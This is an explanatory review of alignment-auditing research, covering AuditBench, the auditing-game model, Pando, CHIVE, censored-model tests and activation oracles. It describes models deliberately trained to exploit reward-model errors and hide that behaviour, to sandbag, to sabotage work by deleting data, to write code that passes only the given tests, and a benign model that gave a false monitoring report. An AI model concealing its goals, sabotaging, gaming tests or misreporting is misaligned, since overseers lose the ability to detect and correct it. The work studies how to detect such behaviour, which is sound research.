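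Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search, a simpler method, works equally well. It ranks training documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and using the same sentence as the query turned up the same documents. The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for that recipe only finds other recipes, but the autoencoder's features for reward-model mistakes were active while the model wrote it. By turning these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features were one reason the model added chocolate.

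An outsider auditing a closed model is in the same position as the team that failed, while anyone can run the semantic search with a fully open model. But one team's failure is weak evidence of how much data access matters, especially because the teams' access to the model also varied, and Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. They also point out that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real model's flaws.

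The documents also made the model easier to question. When it generated text from an empty prompt, it revealed something about reward-model mistakes 2.4% of the time. In a comment on the announcement, Marks calls this an artefact of the training and expects the rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of pretraining.

### An open copy of the model

Claude's weights are not public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They kept the same documents but used DPO to teach the model to exploit the mistakes. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted how many of the mistakes each one exploited, and paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. They then used a second round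 of DPO to teach the model to conceal this behaviour.

After DPO, the model exploited the five held-out mistakes more often. After SFT on the high-scoring answers, it exploited them less often, perhaps because some of those answers didn't exploit a held-out mistake when they could have, which trained the model not to. DPO would not have this effect, because it trains only on the differences between the two answers in a pair.

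The test with new mistakes in the prompt was less successful. It compared preferences attributed to reward models with preferences attributed to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the gap between the two grew by 11 percentage points for Haiku but only slightly for Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The Llama model may therefore have learned to do what the documents describe without learning to please reward models in general. If so, the ground truth is sound for its individual behaviours but less certain for its objective.

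Llama hid the mistakes better than Haiku did. Two techniques had worked on Haiku by taking the model out of its role as the assistant. Haiku revealed something about the mistakes in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message (user persona sampling), and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant (third-person sampling). Both rates were close to zero for Llama, though with 100 samples per technique, only the drop from 11.4% is clearly more than chance.

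Sheshadri and colleagues also found an autoencoder feature that is active when the Llama model exploits various mistakes, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. But they knew the model's objective when they searched, and in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text. They did not run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether a blind team would have recognised what the feature represented.

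Some planted behaviours are hard to notice because they can look just like honest mistakes. In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had auditors look for models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. The AuditBench paper by Sheshadri and colleagues reports that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

### How AuditBench works

Unlike a person, a language model can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer from earlier attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench uses a larger set of models to compare the tools such an agent might use.

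Each AuditBench model is Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving purely positive feedback to Anthropic employees, appear only under certain conditions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on demonstrations, using 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set through synthetic document fine-tuning, using 40,000 generated documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

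Many of the models then confessed to their planted behaviours when asked. In the benchmark's announcement, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9%. To make the audits harder, the researchers collected confessions with an automated red-teaming system and had a language model rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewritten responses or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from separate good and bad examples, so it could also use the original confessions as bad examples. In the announcement, KTO reduced confessions to about 2% or less.

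There are 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession. The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to name ten possible behaviours. Another language model then decides whether any of the ten matches the planted one. The agent audits every model 16 times in each configuration, so each configuration's overall score is based on 896 audits.

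### Scores by tool and training method

Published figures for AuditBench differ between versions. The March 2026 announcement gives a score of about 37% for plain chat, whereas the corrected paper gives 35.5%. The researchers found a bug in the KTO data that taught models to write the user's next message. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The scores below come from the corrected paper.

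| What the agent has besides chat | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion: the model continues many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling: the model writes the user's message in many contexts | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling: the model continues many different openings | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
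| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a second answer from the model with an "honesty" vector added | 22.3% |

A scaffolded tool uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied inputs at once and gives the agent all of the results. Without this scaffolding, the agent must write the inputs itself. Differences of one or two points between tools mean little, because the 896 audits in each configuration cover only 14 behaviours.

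The best tool, scaffolded text completion, gets most of its advantage from the document-trained models. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits when these models had SFT against confession and 82.6% when they had KTO. Its overall score was 58.0%, so its average for the demonstration-trained models must be about 31%. The tool suits models that learned from documents because it prompts them to write more text of that kind. On demonstration-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

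The five white-box tools are two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles (language models that describe another model's activations in words). On document-trained models with SFT against confession, these tools averaged 46.9%, versus 40.2% for plain chat. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with SFT, and with KTO they scored 3.5 to 3.8 points below plain chat.

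Even the gain on document-trained models needs some caution, because the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the scores. The paper's main example of a sparse autoencoder helping comes from one of the 12, a model biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered the bias in one of 16 audits with chat alone and eight of 16 with the autoencoder. The paper's other main example used models outside those 12, which gave Anthropic researchers special treatment. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

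### Why useful evidence often did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran the tool on fixed prompts and asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that produced useful evidence in this test did little to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it had unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. The agent used prefilling more often, but tended to write openings that the audited model would probably have produced anyway.

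Some tools misled the agent. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. Petri's summaries had a similar effect, because its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. After reading the summaries, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. The summaries did help it identify models that defer to users' mistakes, raising its successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 audits. But for models that put animal welfare first, its successes fell from 60 to 37.

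The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder picked out a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

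AuditBench scores therefore depend partly on Haiku 4.5, and the tools might rank differently with a stronger agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

### Whether the models show their planted behaviours

A failed audit counts against a tool only if the model shows the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested every model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and each showed it more than the original Llama did, though not necessarily often.

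In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to a second set of AuditBench models, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They tested the versions trained on demonstrations and KTO, using two criteria registered before the experiment. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 models tested met both criteria.

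| Planted behaviour | Met both criteria |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about specific AI regulations | Yes |
| Withholding help that might harm animals | Yes |
| Only positive feedback for Anthropic researchers | Yes |
| Invented citations on AI safety | Yes |
| Encouraging users to become emotionally attached | Yes |
| Defending the dignity of objects | Yes |
| Code that only passes the given tests | Yes |
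| Hidden messages about AI welfare in synthetic data | No |
| Deferring to users when they are wrong | No |
| Flattery | No |
| Exploitable flaws in reward functions | No |
| Subtle preference for Russia's interests | No |
| Subtle self-promotion | No |
| Growing peppiness | Not tested |

Some of the six failures may be due more to the criteria than to the models. The designers meant the preference for Russia and the self-promotion to be subtle, and a model can flatter people constantly without flattering them much more than the original model did. The result also doesn't apply directly to the Llama models behind the main AuditBench scores. It matters more for work that uses the Qwen versions, such as *WaXup* (2026), which trains models to report their own hidden behaviours. If a tool misses one of these six behaviours, the model may not have shown it enough for the auditor to detect.

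In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents compared a model with a planted secret behaviour to its base model. They found differences, but not the intended behaviour, and the article argues that the model organism was at fault. That may be true, but a failed audit is easy to blame on the model. The argument would be more convincing if the researchers had decided beforehand what counts as showing the behaviour, as Kane and colleagues did.

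The known answer also leaves out side effects of the training, so an agent gets no credit for reporting them. After the KTO fix, Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the retrained models and found that they sometimes made up facts, such as how many parameters PRISM-4 has, or wandered off topic.

### Audits that include clean models

All of the AuditBench scores come from models with a planted behaviour, so they don't measure false alarms. An agent also succeeds if only one of its ten guesses is right, so it could sometimes succeed by listing common faults such as flattery for every model, without having learned anything. Giving the agent a model with no planted behaviour and comparing its ten guesses with the 14 planted behaviours would show how often this happens.

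*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller game at Anthropic that included clean models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two benign versions as controls. An automated agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who did not know which model was which then had two hours to review the results.

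He identified all five correctly, which someone guessing by coin toss would do once in 32 tries. He estimated the probability of being a saboteur at above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. He raised no false alarms, but with only two benign models, his true false alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

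On its own, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually scored individual conversations correctly, but the sabotage didn't stand out in its averages or overall summary because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. One of the benign models, for instance, gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The agent would have caught all three if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial version of Sonnet 4.5, so whether a tool appears to work can depend on which benign models are used for comparison.

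### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues use clean models as part of the audit itself. Their method trains the model on examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets training change only a random fraction $p$ of the parameters. They expect a model that already has the behaviour to learn it more easily under this restriction. With $e(M_p)$ as a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour after such training, and $e(M_1)$ as the score after training without the restriction, they calculate

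$$R=\frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

and compare the result with that of a control model, or with results for other behaviours. If $p$ is too small, neither model learns anything. If it is too large, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

They first tried this on five small models of their own. Each misbehaves in one way, such as ignoring obvious risks to the user, but only when the system prompt says that nobody reviews its replies. Each has a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ten attacks using prefilling and other personas failed to distinguish the models from their controls. Training 5% of the parameters on open examples of the misbehaviour distinguished the model from its control in all five pairs.

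The method also separated all seven AuditBench models that had met the criteria from the original Qwen, most clearly when it trained 10% to 20% of the LoRA parameters. The examples did not have to match the planted behaviour exactly. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks and urging the rapid release of new models. The original Qwen is a weaker control than those in the first experiment because it had none of the AuditBench training, so some of the difference could come from other effects of that training rather than the planted behaviour.

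Some evidence also comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In an earlier search, another group had found prompts that make the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it did not run, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

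An auditor must guess the behaviour before using this method, whereas the AuditBench agent starts without a guess. The method does not reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how often it gives false positives or false negatives.

### Comparing a model with its original

Other recent work on AuditBench uses model diffing. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* splits each layer's weight difference $\Delta W$ into directions, as Zhong and Raghunathan did with OLMo, but keeps only the largest:

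$$\Delta W\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$$

The largest direction may carry the planted behaviour, and the smaller ones the training against confession. If so, adding only the largest back to the original weights should give a model that has the behaviour but no longer hides it. Each of these reduced models answered 15 general questions about unusual habits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses based on the answers.

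This succeeded for 85% to 98% of the document-trained models, depending on the training against confession, but for only 18% to 38% of the demonstration-trained ones. The scores are not directly comparable with those of the AuditBench agent, which used a weaker language model and had no access to the original weights. The gap between the two kinds of model is to be expected, because the questions prompt the models to confess, and demonstration-trained models seldom did so even before any training against it.

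The way AuditBench models are built may also favour the method. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one LoRA addition for the behaviour, froze it, trained another against confession and added the two together:

$$\Delta W=B_1A_1+B_2A_2$$

The behaviour and its concealment are therefore separate parts of the weight difference from the start. If the part for the behaviour is larger, keeping only the largest direction may mostly undo the addition of the concealment. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model does not separate the two, and the method has not been tested on models trained that way.

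*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a black-box alternative called adversarial decoding. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-token scores with those of a reference model and exaggerates the difference during generation, which can make the model produce words it would otherwise almost never produce. It performed as well as the weight method, and it worked without the original model when the reference was a model with a safety prompt.

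The weight method did much worse on the model organism from the 2025 auditing game, which has dozens of planted behaviours instead of one. With only the largest direction, GPT-5 identified none of the 52 reward-model mistakes. With the two largest, it identified three. Adding the third largest did not raise that number, but GPT-5 began to suspect that reward models were involved.

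## Whether internal access adds anything to prompting

Outside auditors can usually question a model but rarely have access to its weights, so it matters whether white-box tools find anything that questioning would miss. A successful audit with these tools doesn't show that they do. Suppose an agent with a sparse autoencoder finds that an assistant favours one company's products. If asking the assistant would have revealed the same bias, the finding is no evidence that the autoencoder is useful. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder.

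One remedy is to compare the agent with another that can only chat. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in AuditBench, where the best prompting tools beat every white-box tool. But AuditBench agents choose their own questions, and its models differ in how much their answers reveal, so a tool's apparent value depends on both. Pando controls both by giving every agent the same ten answers and training each model to give truthful explanations, false ones or none.

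### How Pando works

Each Pando model answers yes or no from ten labelled facts, called fields. Depending on the model, the question is whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. Five of the fields are numbers, such as a car's price, and five have two possible values, such as new or used. A hidden decision tree with one to four levels determines the answer. The trees are random, so knowing about cars doesn't help anyone guess them.

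The researchers used LoRA to train Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 100,000 examples per tree. They kept only models that got more than 95% of new cases right. For each of the three questions and each number of levels, they trained 20 models in each of three versions, which makes 720:

- The truthful version gives its answer and then the real reasons for it.
- The false version gives the right answer for its tree, followed by reasons from a second tree that uses entirely different fields.
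- The version without explanations learns only to answer yes or no.

In one of the paper's examples, a three-level decision tree determines whether the model violates a policy, based on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. In the case shown, oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is 90 out of 100. The user is also unauthorised, has a trust score of 22 and has made a complex request. The model answers yes. The truthful explanation is that oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. The false explanation is that the user is unauthorised, the trust score is low and the request is complex. Both fit this decision. To tell them apart, an agent would need a case where they predict different answers, such as the same request from a trusted, authorised user.

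Ten random cases often miss some of a tree's endpoints, each of which has its own answer. A three-level tree has eight endpoints. If a random case is equally likely to reach any of them, ten cases miss about two on average. With four levels, they miss about eight of 16.

In the test, an agent gets ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool on the same cases. GPT-5.1 turns this into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. The score is the share of the model's decisions that the rule predicts correctly. The prompting agent's tool prefills the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

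### A limit on what a white-box signal can add

Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ any explanation obtained by questioning, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information and the new case, then

$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

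Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the decisions, the explanation and the new case.

The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so if the probability of "yes" is $\eta$, it is right with probability $\frac{1}{2}+|\eta-\frac{1}{2}|$. The tool can help only by changing $\eta$, and the gain in accuracy is at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits this average, and therefore the gain in accuracy, to the square root of half the information gained.

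If a truthful explanation already determines every answer, the information term is zero and no tool can add anything. Otherwise, the limit on what a tool can add is loose, since less than a hundredth of a bit of information allows a gain of five points.

The limit also applies only to perfect predictors. A tool can raise a real agent's score by pointing out something the agent should have worked out from the ten decisions, so a higher score doesn't prove that the tool supplied new information.

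### Results by tool and by type of explanation

The two gradient methods measure how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the words for a field changed slightly. RelP (relevance patching) refines the plain gradient. Circuit tracing maps how internal features affect one another and the answer. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| What the agent has besides ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
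|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's explanations, by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Tree search (a program, not a language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The 90% intervals extend about two points either side, but the differences between methods are more reliable than those intervals suggest because all the methods were tested on the same models. Prompting matched or beat every white-box tool when explanations were truthful. When explanations were false or absent, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable improvement. RelP's lead over the agent with no tools grew to about 10 points when there were only three decisions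 to work from instead of ten.

Agents with white-box tools did not get the model's explanations, so the truthful condition compares the tools with prompting but doesn't measure what the tools would add to prompting.

The last row of the table also makes the gradient result less impressive. The program generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions and takes a vote among the rest. It has no access to the model's internals, yet it came within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations were false. It was written with the knowledge that the rule is a tree, an advantage a real auditor would lack. Still, GPT-5.1 evidently didn't infer all it could from the ten decisions, and some of RelP's benefit may have come from making up for that.

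RelP identified which fields mattered better than the program did. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrongly named ones. For models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the program 68.0% and the agent with neither 61.6%. Knowing the right fields only partly improves predictions, because the agent also needs the thresholds.

### Why the gradient methods did better

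One of the car models answers "yes" whenever the car is used rather than new. When asked about a used 2016 BMW, it gave no reason after "yes, because". RelP scored the car's condition highest, at 7.85, ahead of price at 6.82. The logit lens mostly showed the word "yes" in the later layers, but the agent already knew that answer. One way of selecting autoencoder features found some about a car's condition, along with others about BMW and vehicle safety. These features are active when the prompt mentions their subject, whether or not that subject affects the decision.

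To test this explanation, the researchers had each tool score the importance of the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores is explained by which field was scored, how much more by the field's value, and how much more by whether the model's rule uses the field.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
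| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features that are strong here and rare elsewhere | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only the last column helps predict decisions. The logit lens tends to give the same fields high scores whatever the rule. Choosing autoencoder features by gradient removes that bias, but the descriptions of the chosen features rarely mention cars.

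A gradient estimates what would happen if a field changed, which is close to what the agent has to predict. An auditor who could choose the cases could measure this directly by changing one field at a time. Pando gives every agent the same random cases, so its agents can't do this. The announcement, *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, explains that agents' skill at choosing prompts would otherwise affect the comparison. The control is sensible, but anyone who can compute gradients has the weights and can run as many new cases as they like. The gain from gradients may therefore matter less in a real audit than in the benchmark.

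Better use of the existing tools didn't help much either. The researchers had Claude Code try 78 variants of the agent, which took about 25 hours and $600. The best one beat RelP by only one or two points, and the search found no new source of information.

Pando's models are also unusual. They have 2 billion parameters and follow artificial rules about neatly labelled fields, while the causes of a real model's behaviour may not appear in the prompt at all. The autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma, so they could not have learned features for the planted rules. The models without explanations had learned to answer in one word. When Wang and colleagues retrained some of them to better preserve their general abilities, the logit lens's results improved most where those abilities improved most. A smaller experiment in the original paper, on only 60 models, is consistent with this.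 When the training included ordinary web text, the agent with the logit lens scored 82.8% and the agent without internal access scored 78.4%.

### Predicting the effect of changes to a prompt

Karvonen and colleagues used a procedure they call CHIVE to get known answers without planting behaviours in a model. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours and investigates each one by editing the prompt, running the edited version 30 times and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

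In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in one of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

The known answer here is the measured effect of the edit, not the investigator's explanation, which could be wrong or incomplete. Another model reads the original conversation and a description of an edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by at most 15. Many of the edits without an effect are hard to identify as ineffective, because the investigator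 had thought them promising enough to try.

Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes each activation in words. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) on 1,294 edits.

| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
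| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

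A test like this can fail to detect a useful tool if the predictor ignores it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. With only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. Explanations of the classifiers added little, perhaps because the language models were mostly solving the task themselves. Hiding the category names created a different problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" was then one that just revealed the names.

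Karvonen and colleagues compared predictions made with the tools to predictions made from the conversation alone, which show how much the predictor can work out unaided. The predictor did use the tools, which changed 8% to 16% of its yes-or-no answers, mostly to "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

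The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In Pando, the logit lens and autoencoders had much the same weakness. They picked up what was in the prompt without showing whether it affected the answer. CHIVE did not include gradient methods, the only white-box tools that helped in Pando, so it can't show whether they would help with behaviours nobody planted.

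CHIVE favours prompting by design, because changing the prompt reveals the answer. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks argues that internal access is most likely to help where experiments that change the prompt are difficult. For instance, an auditor may want to know whether a model avoided serious harm only because it recognised a test, but it is hard to build a version of the scenario realistic enough to find out. Marks still counts the result as evidence against the tools, since he had thought they might help on CHIVE. His argument is reasonable, but the cases he has in mind have no known answer to check a tool against.

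Another defence of the tools is that they give auditors hypotheses to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. The published cause was among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new, but they show why case studies need a comparison with what a model can guess from the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, lack this comparison.

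### Censored models as a test of hidden knowledge

Auditors also want to know whether a model is hiding something it knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested tools for this on three families of models trained to keep a secret, such as a word they must not say. Such a secret can be easy to find in a model's internals. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one effective strategy is to look for a concept that is active just before the model answers but appears nowhere in the conversation.

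*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used models that withhold information without having been trained to do so for research. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, or answer them falsely. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows they have at least some of the knowledge.

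The test has 90 questions on 12 subjects. To make an answer key, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects. They split the answers into individual facts, kept those that appeared at least three times and had Gemini 3 Flash check them. This left more than 1,500 facts. If one of them never appears in a Qwen model's answers, the model may be withholding it or may not have learned it, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

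Two prompting methods were among the best. One dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" then replies. The other put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. Ordinary chat examples also helped, so the long context may weaken the censorship whether or not the examples are about honesty. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Having the model write the user's message made the Qwen models less honest, although earlier audits of other models had used this method successfully.

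Access to the weights helped when it was used for training. Fine-tuning the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%, more than any other method. The training data contained nothing on the censored subjects, so the model must have known the facts already. Sparse autoencoders were much less useful, because most of their features only reflected words in the text.

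When shown one of its own answers as if another model had written it, a model detected falsehoods almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Probes on the activations did about as well for the smaller model and worse for the 32-billion-parameter one. Their main advantage is that they take less compute to run.

### The missing training cause

Censored models can test whether a tool brings out hidden facts, and CHIVE can test whether it predicts the effect of an edit. Neither can test a claim about which training data produced a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude such claims. Knowing that the names `max` and `min` misled Gemma does not reveal which training examples taught it to rely on them.

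The same gap remains for Qwen3, whose training data is not public. Its developers may have trained it directly to avoid certain subjects, but some of its false statements could also come from pretraining text or from answers written by another censored model. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset made the model more truthful, while training on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions made it less truthful. Answers from a censored model can therefore make another model less honest even when the questions are unrelated to censorship, but this result doesn't establish that Qwen3 became censored in this way.

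## Tools that put a model's internals into words

A sparse autoencoder or the logit lens gives an auditor a list of features or words to interpret. Three newer tools instead produce sentences, which can state a cause, including one in the training data. All three use a language model to write the sentences, so the output can be fluent but false.

| Tool | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
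| Activation oracle | Activations and a question about them | Questions with known answers, and prediction of nearby text | An answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | How closely a second model can rebuild the activation from the text | A short description |
| Introspection adapter (added weights) | A fine-tuned model and a question about its habits | Descriptions of behaviours planted in hundreds of other models | The model's report on itself |

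### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to read the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder per activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

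$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it had to identify the instructions an assistant was following, in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. All the activations came from the original model, so the oracle must generalize to succeed on a fine-tuned version.

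The main test used the models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*. The oracle named the secret word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. The oracle beat the earlier white-box tools on all three kinds of secret but matched or beat the best prompting method on only two.

An oracle can also answer correctly by inferring the surrounding text from the activations. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. On the open-weight models, it got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle was therefore using information that fine-tuning had added to the weights. But the fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly, so an auditor would need the oracle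 only if the model withheld the facts.

The oracle came closest to identifying a training influence when it received the difference in activations between an original model and a fine-tuned version, such as one trained on risky financial advice. An agent using its answers scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the training data. An earlier model-diffing method did equally well. Neither result shows which training examples mattered, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that ordinary post-training changes a model in many more ways than these narrow fine-tunes do.

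Oracles also guess when they lack the information to answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes this partly to the training questions, many of which asked for details that the activations probably did not contain. Replacing those questions improved the benchmark score more than any other single change. Auditors can also filter out guesses by asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. Keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

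Some of the oracles' apparent failures come from the scoring. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" still separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.83.

### Natural language autoencoders and the auditing game

A natural language autoencoder needs no labelled answers. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

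$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

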